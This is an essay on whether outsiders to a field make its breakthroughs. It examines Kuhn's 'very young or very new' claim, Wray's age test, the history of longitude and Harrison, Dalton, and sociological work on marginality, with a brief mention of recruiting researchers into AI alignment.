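# Do outsiders to a field produce its breakthroughs?

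## Who counts as an outsider, and what would show an advantage?

The idea that outsiders make a field's breakthroughs dates back to at least 1667, when Thomas Sprat, who wrote an early history of the Royal Society of London, linked inventiveness with being a stranger to a trade. The version people quote today comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularised the word "paradigm". He used it for the shared achievements and standards that define a field's problems and what counts as solving them. Kuhn wrote that people who introduce a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton uses the passage in his UC Davis (2022) lecture slides.

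Defenders of the claim now tend to argue by listing examples. *The genius of the amateur*, a magazine essay in Works in Progress, begins with a draper who was the first person to observe bacteria (Antonie van Leeuwenhoek), a clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea (John Harrison), a musician who discovered Uranus (William Herschel) and a Hollywood actress who helped invent secure wireless communication (Hedy Lamarr). It later cites Albert Einstein, who published four groundbreaking papers in 1905 while working as a patent examiner; Alfred Wegener, who had no formal background in geology when he proposed that continents drift; and John Hopfield, a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties and later shared a Nobel Prize. The essay's explanation is that insiders know more but grow attached to their theories, which makes them good at refining those theories but bad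 at replacing them, while outsiders have less to give up.

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Lau, Holmes and Africa's *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a write-up of an October 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimates that all alignment work so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. UK AISI's grant programme, *The Alignment Project*, accordingly seeks researchers from many fields who may never have considered the topic, in the hope that a new approach will add more than another person working on an existing one.

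The stories on the list are mostly sound, but one draper's breakthrough doesn't show how likely drapers are to make one. Works in Progress also uses "outsider" for people from another discipline, people who work outside established institutions and people early in their careers. These groups overlap much less than the single word suggests.

### The meanings of "outsider"

At its broadest, an outsider is someone without an established position in a field. There are at least five ways to lack one.

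Historians of science usually define an outsider as someone trained in another field. *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences* (Dietrich 2006), a chapter written with Oren Harman to introduce a set of biographies, counts only people who moved from another intellectual community into an area of biology that was new to them. It deliberately leaves out people whose religion, ethnicity or gender set them apart. The collection still includes borderline cases. Some are "insider-outsiders" who crossed from one branch of biology to another, such as François Jacob, who went from bacteria to mice. Another is Robert MacArthur, who is placed among the outsiders from mathematics although his doctorate was in ecology and his father was a geneticist.

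Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, treat the same idea as a matter of degree. They define technical marginality as the distance between a person's expertise and the field of the problem. They distinguish it from social marginality, the distance between a person and the establishment of their own profession, and use being a woman in science as a proxy for the latter. A woman with a chemistry doctorate who solves a chemistry problem is therefore socially marginal but technically central. Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to Covid-19 vaccines, was also an outsider in the social sense, because she lacked standing in her profession although she was a biochemist working on a biochemical problem.

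An outsider can also be someone early in a career, which is half of Kuhn's phrase. Werner Heisenberg, who formulated the uncertainty principle at 25, appears among the outsiders in Works in Progress, though by then he had a doctorate in physics and was working with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Being new to a team is different because it depends on one's collaborators, so a specialist with thirty years in the field is still new to a group she has just joined.

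The last meaning of "outsider" is someone without a research post. Eric Betzig quit Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, and in 2005 he and Harold Hess built a new kind of microscope in Hess's living room with about $25,000 of parts from eBay. Betzig had no laboratory at the time, but he had worked professionally in optics for years.

Whether a scientist counts as an outsider depends on the definition. Suppose a 26-year-old woman who has studied only physics since school has just joined a group in a leading laboratory, where she has a funded doctoral place. She is an outsider by career age (the years since a first publication), by newness to the team, and by sex, if that is used as the mark of social marginality. She is an insider by training and by research post. If she makes a discovery, it will count as an outsider's under three of these definitions and an insider's under the other two.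 Einstein in 1905 would also be classified both ways, because he had a short career and no academic job but held a degree in physics. These differences limit what a study can show, so evidence that young physicists do physics well is not evidence that physicists should move into biology.

The date matters too, as John Harrison's case shows. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude, a sum that the American Institute of Physics's *Book spotlight* (2025) puts at more than 600 years' wages for a skilled tradesman. A navigator can work out longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place, so a clock that kept accurate time at sea would solve the problem. Harrison was a carpenter who taught himself clockmaking, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, and he lived 180 miles from London. His lack of a formal apprenticeship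 probably helped him. His temperature compensation, his use of wood and his preference for wide swings of the pendulum or balance all departed from what trained makers assumed, according to another Royal Museums Greenwich piece on the lessons of his career.

*Lessons Learned From Outside Innovators* (Ferriani and Cattani, 2025) describes the rest of Harrison's story as a tireless struggle against the academic establishment until King George III took an interest. The chronology does not fit that account well. When Harrison first came to London, he quickly got a meeting with Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal, who sent him to George Graham, a leading clockmaker. Graham became a lasting ally, as Ferriani and Cattani acknowledge. In 1737 the Commissioners of Longitude agreed to pay Harrison £500. The Royal Society gave him its Copley Medal in 1749 (Science Museum Group, *Harrison, John 1693*),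 about ten years before he finished H4, the watch that met the terms of the prize. His son William, who had quarrelled bitterly with the Commissioners by the time he wrote, conceded that until about 1761 the family had "no difficulties to encounter besides those which nature threw in our way". The king helped later, in the fight over the money. Harrison was an outsider by training all his life, but he had gained an insider's access to patrons and experts some twenty years before H4.

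### What counts as a breakthrough

Researchers who test the claim also need a rule for picking out breakthroughs. The common ones are these:

- Prizes: a committee, usually of established scientists, honours the work, sometimes decades later.
- Top-cited papers: the paper is among the most cited in its field and year, often the top 10%, 5% or 1%.
- Disruption: later papers cite the work without citing what it built on, which raises its score on an index from -1 to 1.
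- Novelty: the paper combines sources or topics that earlier papers rarely combined.
- A solved problem: whoever posed the problem accepts the answer.
- Historical judgement: a historian picks the work out as a turning point.

The choice of measure can determine the result. Works in Progress reports that interdisciplinary papers collect most of their citations around seven years after publication, against three for specialised ones, so a researcher who stops counting at year four will include the specialised papers' peak and miss the interdisciplinary papers'. Measuring novelty has the opposite bias, because people from other fields score well on unusual combinations of ideas almost by construction, and a new combination can still be wrong. Solving a posted problem is the clearest of the six measures, but it leaves out discoveries that answer a question nobody has posed. Wegener could not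 have won a prize this way for noticing that the coastlines of distant continents match.

### Share, rate and gain

Suppose the definitions are fixed. "Outsiders have an advantage" can still refer to any of three numbers:

- the share of breakthroughs that outsiders made;
- the rate of breakthroughs per outsider who tried;
- the gain from adding one more outsider to the people already at work.

Lists of outsiders who made breakthroughs are weak evidence of the share of breakthroughs that outsiders make, and they don't show the rate at which outsiders succeed. Suppose 100 insiders work on a field's problems and 4 make a breakthrough, while 10,000 outsiders try and 6 do. Outsiders then make 60% of the breakthroughs, but their success rate is 0.06%, compared with 4% for insiders. A randomly chosen insider is about 67 times as likely to succeed as a randomly chosen outsider. The outsiders' share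 is high only because there are so many of them.

For the same reason, the share of winners who are outsiders means little unless we know the share of outsiders in the pool they came from. Works in Progress looked at about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, found 18 whose citations link AI with brain science, and reports that 14 of the 18 (78%) had at least partly interdisciplinary training. It gives no figure for how many people working between the two fields had such training but won no prize. The 18 were also chosen because they had connected two fields, so it would be odd if most of them had studied only one.

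Success rates per person can understate how well outsiders do, because outsiders may spend less time on the problems. Suppose each of the 100 insiders works on them for 50 weeks and each of the 10,000 outsiders for one. The insiders have then put in 5,000 weeks for 4 breakthroughs, or 0.08% per week, and the outsiders 10,000 weeks for 6, or 0.06% per week. The 67-fold gap per person shrinks to about 1.3-fold per week of work. Real data seldom include hours worked, so a low success rate among outsiders may mostly reflect how little time they spent.

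Someone deciding whom to recruit needs the gain, which can point the other way from the rate. Extend the example so that the field has 20 open problems, 4 of which yield to the methods every insider learned as a student. The 100 insiders have found those 4. A 101st insider with the same methods will find the same 4 again, so the gain from hiring her is zero, even though insiders succeed at a rate of 4%. An extra outsider has only a 0.06% chance of solving anything, but she brings something that the insiders have not tried, and any success of hers is likely to be one of the problems they left. If her chances match those of the outsiders before her, it takes about 1,667 more like her to expect one more breakthrough. (Her chances may be a little worse, since outsiders can duplicate each other too.)

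The expected gain from one more person is a sum over the open problems. Each term is the chance that nobody has solved the problem yet, multiplied by the chance that the new person solves it given that everyone so far has failed. If a hundred people with the same training have failed, their methods probably do not work on the problem, so a hundred-and-first person with that training has almost no chance of solving it. Their failure is much weaker evidence against a method that none of them used.

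Jeppesen and Lakhani borrow an illustration of why a different method can matter so much. On ordinary x and y axes, a rectangle is easy to describe and a circle is awkward. In polar coordinates, which give each point a distance from the centre and an angle, the circle is "distance equals r" and the rectangle is hard to describe. Neither system is better in general, and someone who knows only one will find one of the shapes needlessly hard. Jeppesen and Lakhani also retell a case in which a firm was stuck on a chemical engineering problem until an outside physicist treated it as a problem in electromagnetism.

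All of this depends on the insiders having run out of approaches. If 100 insiders are too few to have tried the field's own methods properly, a 101st may still be the best person to add. The cost also depends on who pays for the failures. Someone who posts a prize pays for one award and the labour of reading 1,667 entries. An employer who hired the same 1,667 people for a year each would pay 1,667 salaries, which would be worth the extra money only if a year of full-time work made an outsider much more likely to succeed than a week of spare time did. The invented numbers don't show whether it would, so an argument for open contests may not apply to hiring.

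### Who is missing from the data

Even a researcher who knows which of these numbers she wants will seldom find it in the record, because the people, papers and problems she sees have already been selected. These selection effects do not all bias the results in the same direction.

The best-known problem is that failed outsiders usually leave no trace. Longitude is a rare exception, because the Board of Longitude kept the letters it received. Two volumes of them survive under the heading "Impracticable Schemes", with title pages added by nineteenth-century archivists, one of which reads "wild proposals chiefly resulting from dreams". The University of Cambridge mentions prisoners who offered solutions in return for their release, and a Mr William Lester, whose experiment with a lens and a globe carried the risk, underlined by the Board, that "you will set fire to London". Royal Museums Greenwich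 lists among the failures George Wedel of Holstein's proposal to find longitude by proving that the earth does not move, and Jane Squire's division of the sky into more than a million segments. Outsiders who are free of a field's assumptions can also be ignorant of its results. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, the proposals in one of the volumes all date from after Harrison had received most of his reward, yet they treat the problem as unsolved, and only one of the correspondents seems to have known of his work.

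Not all of these people were cranks. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Institution Weighed Down by Impractical Proposals?*, point out that much of the labelling came from George Airy, a later Astronomer Royal, who reorganised the papers from the 1840s onwards. The Board itself separated schemes it thought unsound from schemes that fell outside its business. Some of the failed proposals were respectable. The Board arranged sea trials for Samuel Parlour's shoulder-mounted telescope support, which turned out to be unsteady in strong winds. Some of the people who failed were not outsiders. William Whiston, who proposed with Humphry Ditton that moored ships should fire signal rockets, had held Newton's old chair of mathematics at Cambridge. The archive therefore shows that many outsiders tried, but it doesn't give a clean count of them. Listing Harrison among the successes while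 leaving these people out makes outsiders' odds look far better than they were.

Ferriani and Cattani's article argues mostly from the successes of Harrison, Karikó, the designer Coco Chanel and the film director Quentin Tarantino. But they also mapped the collaborations of about 12,000 Hollywood artists, including people who did not succeed. According to the University of Bologna's *Innovation Begins with Outsiders*, the most creatively successful were in a zone between the edge of the network and its centre. Film is not science, and position in a network is another meaning of "outsider". Still, once the researchers counted the unsuccessful people too, those at the far edge no longer had an advantage.

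A second distortion works against outsiders, because those who succeed become insiders and a researcher who classifies them late will misclassify them. Hopfield, for example, is now a founding figure in the theory of neural networks. A researcher who sorted scientists by their standing in 1749, when Harrison received the medal, would have counted him as a member of the establishment. Biographers can also make the opposite error and keep calling someone an outsider long after they have become an insider.

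Most large studies observe only published work. The geneticist George Price, who had trained as a chemist, got his most important paper into *Nature* because Bill Hamilton, an established biologist, tricked the editor into taking it. Dietrich and Harman doubt that it would have appeared otherwise. For each outsider who had such help, there may be several who didn't and whose papers are in no database. This can make outsiders look better than they are. If reviewers accept an insider's paper when it rates 5 out of 10 but an outsider's only when it rates 7, the average published outsider paper will be better than the average published insider paper, even if the two groups submitted work of the same quality. Works in Progress reports that researchers who crossed between distant fields produced work three times as likely to reach the top 10% by citations. Some of that may be a real benefit of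 crossing and some may be the result of a higher bar, and the figure alone cannot separate the two.

Finally, insiders decide which problems outsiders see. The firms that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied posted research problems that their own staff had failed to solve despite long effort. They didn't post the problems their staff had solved, so a good result for outsiders is evidence of how much they help with leftover problems, but little evidence of how often they would solve ordinary ones.

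By the 1760s, astronomers could find longitude from the moon's position against the stars. Yet longitude is usually presented as the classic problem that a field left unsolved, with an unknown clockmaker, John Harrison, proving Isaac Newton wrong to insist on an astronomical solution. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes the Board weighing Harrison's watch, H4, alongside the lunar tables of Tobias Mayer, a professional astronomer. The Board went on to oversee a yearly almanac that sailors needed for the lunar method, while marine chronometers were at first very expensive and spread slowly. Harrison's watch was eventually the more convenient solution.

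## Did Kuhn's revolutionaries come from outside their fields?

Some of them did, but Kuhn didn't count how many. He based the "very young" half of his claim mostly on the impression that lists of great discoveries make on a reader, and he supported the "very new" half only with examples. The philosopher K. Brad Wray later checked the "very young" half against Kuhn's own cases and rejected it. The "very new" half has been tested much less.

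### What Kuhn claimed, and why

In Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Newton's optics and Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity are two examples of a paradigm. Researchers who share a paradigm can stop arguing about foundations and do what Kuhn calls normal science, extending the paradigm to new cases and making its predictions more exact. He compares this to solving puzzles. The researcher assumes there is an answer, and if she doesn't find it, her colleagues blame her and not the theory.

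An anomaly is a result that the paradigm gave people no reason to expect. Most anomalies don't lead to a new paradigm. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, theory accounted for only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, including, briefly, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut. In 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics and the law didn't need changing.

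Occasionally nobody can resolve an important anomaly. More of the field's leading researchers turn to it, their partial fixes conflict, and eventually few of them agree on the rules. Kuhn calls this a crisis. In *The Response to Crisis*, the chapter with the remark about newcomers, he gives three ways a crisis can end: the old methods solve the problem after all, researchers leave it for a later generation, or someone proposes a new paradigm and wins the dispute over it. Only the third is a paradigm change, or scientific revolution.

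A field needs a first paradigm before it can have a revolution. Kuhn's best example of a preparadigmatic field, one with no agreed paradigm yet, is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as leading experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and repulsion a side effect, some thought the two were equally basic, and others pictured electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. Each group could explain some experiments but struggled with the rest. The fluid theorists' attempts to bottle electricity led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and Franklin's explanation of the jar won over most of the field. Kuhn admitted that his division between the stages before and after a first paradigm was too schematic, because each rival school already had something much like a paradigm.

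Kuhn ends his account of crisis by remarking that the inventors of a new paradigm are almost always "either very young or very new to the field" (p. 90 in the later editions). He argues that years of normal science teach researchers to take the rules for granted, so when the rules stop working, their first response is to apply them harder. People with less practice are more likely to see that the rules have failed and to think of others.

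This mechanism applies less widely than people who quote the passage tend to assume. It requires established rules, so it explains less in a preparadigmatic field, although members of a rival school can be as stubborn as anyone. It also requires the rules to be failing. The people who wanted to rewrite Newton's law to account for the motion of the Moon's perigee had loosened their commitment to it, and they were wrong. Kuhn also describes the new paradigm as coming to someone deeply immersed in the crisis, not someone ignorant of the field.

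If practice creates commitment, youth is a stand-in for having spent few years in the field. A 50-year-old who arrived last year should be less committed than a 32-year-old who has worked on nothing else for a decade. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) starts from a similar idea, that each move into a new field makes a researcher a newcomer again and weakens old attachments, so it measures movement between fields separately from career age.

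Kuhn knew that the evidence was thin. In a footnote, he called the point about youth so common as to be a cliché and wrote that almost any list of fundamental contributions would seem to confirm it, but that it badly needed systematic study. The psychologist Harvey Lehman had collected a great deal of data on age and achievement by 1953, but Kuhn objected that Lehman had not separated the contributions that rebuilt a field's basic concepts from the others, or asked what was special about scientists who did important work late. The footnote deals only with youth, and Kuhn cited nothing for his claim about newcomers to a field.

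### Dalton, the best case for "very new"

Kuhn did have an outsider in John Dalton, whose atomic theory he considered perhaps the fullest example of a scientific revolution in his book. Until the last stages of that work, Dalton was a meteorologist with no interest in chemistry.

Chemists around 1800 explained that substances combined through forces of affinity, and they counted solutions such as salt water as compounds. Because salt water can be weak or strong, it seemed obvious that compounds did not have fixed proportions. Joseph Proust argued that all chemical reactions occurred in fixed proportions, and Claude-Louis Berthollet argued that they did not. Both had impressive experiments, but neither could win, because whenever Berthollet produced a compound whose proportions varied, Proust called it a mixture.

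Dalton wanted to know how water absorbs gases and how the atmosphere absorbs water. He thought of both as physical processes in which affinity played no part. He then had to explain why solutions are uniform, and he thought he could do so if he knew the relative sizes and weights of the atoms. He turned to chemistry to find them, assuming from the start that in a truly chemical reaction atoms combine one to one or in some other simple whole-number ratio. On that assumption, compounds must have fixed proportions, and anything with variable proportions isn't a compound.

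The assumption changed how chemists read numbers they already had. They had recorded the two oxides of carbon as 56% and 72% oxygen by weight, percentages that show no obvious pattern. Per unit of carbon, however, the first contains about 1.3 units of oxygen (56 divided by 44) and the second about 2.6 (72 divided by 28), a ratio of one to two. Proust's own measurements of the two oxides of copper did not fit. They gave a ratio of 1.47 to 1 where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1, and chemists took almost another generation to bring the measurements into line.

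Dalton fits Kuhn's mechanism well. He brought questions from another subject and had no stake in affinity theory. He also needed the chemists, who had made the measurements his idea explained and who corrected the ones it didn't. But others on Kuhn's list look different. Wilhelm Roentgen had been a physicist for a quarter century when he discovered X-rays, and Kuhn names him among the people whose own paradigm the discovery upset.

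### Wray's test of "very young"

Wray published his test in *Social Studies of Science* in 2003. He took 24 revolutionary figures from Kuhn's book and checked how old they had been. Using Kuhn's own examples avoided the charge that he had tailored the list. His later article, *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, presented the case to general readers. Wray counted scientists as young up to 35, middle-aged from 36 to 45 and old from 46. The cutoff of 35 is generous to Kuhn, who wrote "very young", and Wray notes that some physicists and mathematicians would set it at 30.

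Wray grants that young scientists made a large share of the famous discoveries, but he estimates that they also made up about 45% of all scientists between 1700 and 1960. Relative to their numbers, they were not especially likely to make a significant discovery. Middle-aged scientists were the most likely to make a revolutionary one, which he attributes to their having colleagues to call on and access to expensive equipment by that age.

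The 45% is plausible if the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, as Wray says. If everyone starts at 25 and retires at 70, there will be half as many 40-year-olds as 25-year-olds, a quarter as many 55-year-olds and an eighth as many 70-year-olds. About 46% of scientists will then be under 36, compared with 24% in a profession of constant size. On Wray's figure, about 11 of the 24 would have been young even if age made no difference.

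This is a good objection to arguing from lists of young geniuses, but one weak point of the test is how it dates discoveries. Wray gives Galileo's age as 52 when he found that the rate of fall does not depend on weight, yet Galileo was already writing about falling bodies in his twenties. (He also worked before 1700, when Wray's estimate of the age structure begins.) Charles Darwin, though outside Kuhn's physics and chemistry, shows how much the choice of date can matter. He was 29 when he conceived of natural selection, as the blog Nintil notes in a review of research on age and science, and 50 when he published *On the Origin of Species*.

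Deciding whom to credit with a discovery is similarly difficult. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, at 41, but thought it was a form of ordinary air. Antoine Lavoisier, ten years younger, had worked out by 1777 that it was a distinct gas. Kuhn declined to name either man as the sole discoverer, so whether oxygen counts as the work of a middle-aged man or a young one depends on whom a researcher credits.

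Twenty-four cases are enough to reject the idea that revolutionaries are almost always young, but too few to rule out a moderate advantage for the young. Suppose scientists under 36 made up 45% of the profession but started 60% of revolutions, so that each was nearly twice as likely as an older colleague to start one. A researcher would want at least 16 young scientists among the 24 to be reasonably sure that the excess wasn't luck, and she would find that many only about a third of the time.

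The larger gap is that Wray tested only age, while Kuhn wrote "young *or* new". Dalton was about 37 when he drew up his first table of atomic weights, so Wray's age bands make him middle-aged. He therefore counts against Kuhn, even though he is the clearest newcomer in the book. Wray's other examples of late achievers include Louis Pasteur, who did much of his work on bacteria between 55 and 58 but had trained as a chemist. Only people who were neither young nor new, such as Roentgen at 50, count against Kuhn's full claim.

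Testing the full claim would require recording what each of the 24 had trained in and how long they had worked in the field they changed. It would also require knowing what share of all scientists are young or new to their field. If 45% are young and, to invent a figure, a quarter of the older ones have recently changed fields, that share is 59%. To support Kuhn's "almost always", the share among revolutionaries would have to be higher than the real figure for all scientists, which nobody knows.

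Even a perfect count of the 24 would reflect Kuhn's choice of examples more than science itself. He wrote that he had chosen most of them for their familiarity, and he kept to the physical sciences partly because those were what he knew. He had trained as a theoretical physicist, and quantum mechanics was one of his main cases. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, a study of great twentieth-century achievements, found that the age at which people made them varied much more over time than between fields, with especially large swings in physics in the 1920s and 1930s. Kuhn's impression that revolutionaries tend to be young may come partly from that period.

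### How many breakthroughs are revolutions?

The discussion so far concerns people who replaced a paradigm, but most breakthroughs don't replace one. *A typology of scientific breakthroughs* (Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken, 2020) sorts 335 articles that reported breakthroughs by three yes-or-no features. Most of the breakthroughs had two of these features, in that the work set out to answer an open question and the result was in line with the existing literature. Discoveries that shifted a paradigm were rare. In Kuhn's terms, most of these breakthroughs look like very good normal science, for which he thought commitment to the rules was an asset.

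Wuestman and colleagues also found that articles answering an open question were cited more than those that began without one. Defining breakthroughs as highly cited papers will therefore miss some discoveries that nobody was looking for. This would undercount outsiders' breakthroughs if outsiders make a disproportionate share of those discoveries, but the typology does not classify discoverers by background.

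Revolutions look even scarcer if they must be important, original and a break with the past all at once. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, ranked US patents from 1982 to 2015 on each quality and compared them with patents by members of the National Inventors Hall of Fame. A patent's lowest ranking determined how well it matched the inductees' patents, so great impact could not make up for middling novelty. If the three rankings were unrelated, only one patent in 8,000 would be in the top 5% on all of them. However, the benchmark is a hall of fame for inventors, and patents are very different from scientific revolutions like Copernicus's.

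The figure is much higher for physics prizes. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, used the Nobel Foundation's texts on the physics prizes of 1972 to 2024 to identify 33 discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property. In 19 of them, the observation came first and physicists then had to make sense of it. Theorists had predicted the other 14. The Nobel texts describe 21 of the 33 discoveries (64%) as revolutionary. These include 14 of the 19 that began with an observation, which is roughly what Kuhn would have expected, but also 7 of the 14 predicted discoveries, which he would have classed as normal science.

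The figures differ mainly because the samples and definitions differ. Schindler looked only at Nobel-winning work, used "revolutionary" in a looser sense than Kuhn's, and relied on texts written to explain why the winners deserved a prize. His sample also shows how hard it has become to assign a single age to the people behind a revolution. One of the 19 surprises is the first planet found orbiting a sun-like star, which forced astronomers to revise their theory of how planets form. Michel Mayor, 53, found it with his doctoral student Didier Queloz, 29.

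The lower estimates matter more for the wider question about outsiders, since few breakthroughs are of Nobel standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of breakthroughs are revolutions, and that outsiders make 80% of those but 10% of the rest. Kuhn would be right about revolutions, but outsiders would make only 13.5% of all breakthroughs.

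## Do marginal scientists found new specialties?

People trained in other fields helped to found several specialties, including bacteriology, experimental psychology and X-ray astronomy. Sociologists have disagreed about why, and about whether being marginal makes a scientist more likely to innovate. Kuhn thought newcomers could replace a field's rules because they had little practice in following them. Some sociologists in the 1960s put more weight on careers, arguing that newcomers innovate because they want to keep the standing and methods of their old profession.

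### Pasteur, Freud and the double role

The sociologist Joseph Ben-David developed the idea in *Roles and Innovations in Medicine* (1960). He took up the old view that inventions usually come from people outside the occupation they affect, who are "not bound by professional customs and traditions". This was puzzling once research became a profession, because people without scientific training could seldom contribute, and those with it had usually absorbed the customs too. Ben-David answered that a person can combine two roles, for example by bringing a researcher's training to a practitioner's problems.

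His cases were bacteriology and psychoanalysis. Louis Pasteur was a chemist who worked on fermentation, a practical concern for makers of wine and beer. He based his later medical work on an analogy between fermentation and infectious disease. Sigmund Freud trained in a physiology laboratory in Vienna, then went into medical practice because research did not pay enough to support a family. He still wanted to be a scientist, so he treated his work with patients as research.

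Neither case fits the word "outsider" neatly. Robert Koch, the other founder of bacteriology, was a district doctor when he worked out the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium in 1876. He was far from the universities, but he belonged to the profession that bacteriology changed. Pasteur was an outsider to medicine, but he couldn't have been an outsider to bacteriology, which did not exist yet. Dietrich and Harman place him and Gregor Mendel among the "outsiders before the inside", who worked while biology's boundaries were still forming.

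Psychoanalysts had reasons to present themselves as marginal. According to *Strategic self-marginalization*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm used the theme of marginality in his popular books when psychoanalysis was the orthodoxy in American academic psychiatry. Swedish psychoanalysts' marginality was also partly rhetorical. A historian who relies on how members of a movement described themselves could therefore overestimate how many of its innovators were marginal.

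### How physiology got into philosophy

Ben-David's best-developed case is psychology. In *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, Ben-David and Collins (1966) asked why experimental psychology became a lasting specialty in Germany in the late nineteenth century. The ideas alone could not explain it, because they were available earlier. Hermann von Helmholtz had measured the speed of nerve impulses by 1850, and Gustav Fechner published methods for measuring sensation in 1860, but neither trained a line of students who made careers in psychology.

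Ben-David and Collins therefore traced who had taught whom and looked for people whose students went on to train psychologists of their own. The most important was Wilhelm Wundt, who opened a psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879 and supervised more than 180 doctoral dissertations.

Their explanation starts from the German academic job market. In the 1850s and 1860s the universities created many separate chairs of physiology, a subject that professors of anatomy had often taught. Fairly young men filled the chairs and stayed in them for decades, so by about 1870 a junior physiologist had poor prospects. Philosophy offered more chairs but had lost prestige to the natural sciences, so a physiologist who moved there would improve his chances of a professorship but join a less respected discipline.

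He could then become a conventional philosopher and accept the loss of status, or remain a scientist by applying the methods of physiology to philosophers' questions about sensation and the mind. Ben-David and Collins called the second choice role hybridization, in which someone brings the methods of one professional role into another and so creates a new role. They contrasted it with combining ideas from two fields, which creates no new job and so seldom starts a lasting tradition. In their view, role hybridization started psychology's "take-off into sustained growth".

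Wundt's career fits this pattern. He taught physiology at Heidelberg for 17 years but did not get Helmholtz's chair there when it became vacant in 1871. He took a chair of philosophy in Zurich in 1874 and another in Leipzig in 1875.

France and Britain serve as comparisons because both had people with the relevant ideas. In Britain, much of the work came from men whose income and standing did not depend on a university post. Francis Galton, who measured differences in mental ability, lived on inherited money, so he had no blocked career to escape and no need to turn his interests into a profession. France had salaried academics, but an individual could be given a post there without creating a career that others could follow. The Collège de France gave Théodule Ribot a chair of experimental psychology in 1888, while Alfred Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, never held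 a French chair and trained few successors. The United States adopted the new role ready-made when Americans who had studied with Wundt returned to universities that were expanding quickly.

This comparison is better evidence than a list of successful outsiders, because it includes countries where the ideas existed without the specialty taking off. But it covers very few countries, and they differed in many ways. German universities led the world in most laboratory sciences at the time, so they might have led in psychology regardless of the relative standing of physiology and philosophy. The job market better explains why the laboratory developed inside philosophy than why it developed in Germany.

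The dates are also a problem for this explanation, because Wundt combined physiology and psychology before he held a chair of philosophy. He was already publishing on the psychology of perception around 1860, and the first part of his main textbook, *Principles of Physiological Psychology*, came out in 1873, while he was still at Heidelberg. Poor prospects in physiology may have encouraged him, but the conflict between his old role and his new one cannot have given him the idea.

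*Psychologism* (Kusch, 1995) names six key figures of the new psychology: Wundt, Franz Brentano, Carl Stumpf, Hermann Ebbinghaus, Georg Elias Müller and Oswald Külpe. Only Wundt had come from a post in physiology. Brentano, Stumpf, Ebbinghaus and Müller trained mainly in philosophy, and Külpe was Wundt's student. Role hybridization describes how the largest school began, but most of the leaders were philosophers, insiders by training, who adopted a laboratory method from outside.

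The new role was also less secure than "take-off" suggests. Even after Wundt founded his laboratory, psychology was not an independent discipline in German universities, and experimental psychologists went on competing for chairs of philosophy. In a 1913 petition, 107 philosophers opposed giving them any more of these chairs. Kusch calls the philosophers' reaction "role purification". Wundt opposed separating the two fields, partly because he thought psychologists still needed philosophy. If founding a specialty means giving it jobs of its own, the Germans had not finished by 1913, and the Americans had gone further.

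### Specialties built around a technique

A researcher can also found a specialty by applying a technique to new material, without changing profession as Wundt did. John Law, in *The Development of Specialties in Science* (1973), studied X-ray protein crystallography, in which researchers work out a protein's shape from the pattern X-rays make when they pass through its crystals. In 1934 J. D. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) obtained the first good X-ray photograph of a protein crystal, after finding that the crystal had to stay wet. Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin in 1937 and had a rough structure 22 years later.

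Jeppesen and Lakhani cite three studies as evidence that major innovators tended to be marginal to the field they changed: Law's, Ben-David's on medicine, and one on molecular biology, where many of the early leaders came from physics. The crystallographers were marginal to protein chemistry, but they were among the leading experts in crystallography, and they used that expertise to solve the problem. Few protein chemists could have done the work, even with a fresh view of the problem.

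All three studies are also of specialties that succeeded, so they leave out anyone who took a method into a new subject and failed.

Mattei Dogan and Robert Pahre extended the argument to the social sciences in *Creative Marginality* (1990). As disciplines grow, they split into specialties, and Dogan and Pahre argued that innovation comes mostly from people who combine pieces of two or more specialties. They called such people marginal because they work at the edges of their disciplines, although many hold good posts and have excellent reputations. Dogan and Pahre also described a "paradox of density", in which a crowded subject yields less innovation per researcher than a thinly populated one.

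Dogan and Pahre dismissed interdisciplinarity as a false notion because nobody masters two whole disciplines, and people instead combine parts of them. This usefully corrects stories about a single outsider, but it also makes it harder to test whether marginal scientists found new specialties. Almost all original work combines things that were previously separate, so if marginality means working where specialties meet, most innovators are marginal by definition.

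### The dispute over X-ray astronomy

By the 1980s, sociologists were using "marginal" as loosely as other writers use "outsider". In *Marginality and Innovation in Science* (1983), Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh challenged the general claim that marginal scientists are especially likely to innovate, using X-ray astronomy as their test. Dean Keith Simonton, who has long defended a link between marginality and creativity, answered in 1984 with *Is the Marginality Effect All That Marginal?* The political scientist Roger Handberg published a separate response, and Gieryn and Hirsh replied to both critics in a single page.

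Researchers disagreed about how to measure marginality and how much it matters. Gieryn and Hirsh had given the usual reason for expecting an effect, a "focused naïveté" that leaves people usefully ignorant of a field's assumptions and so willing to attack problems that specialists think impossible or dull. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani's summary of the literature, some researchers looked for such people by technical marginality and others by social attributes such as age, institution and where they had studied. Someone from another field should be naive in this way, but it's much less clear that someone with a job at a minor university would be.

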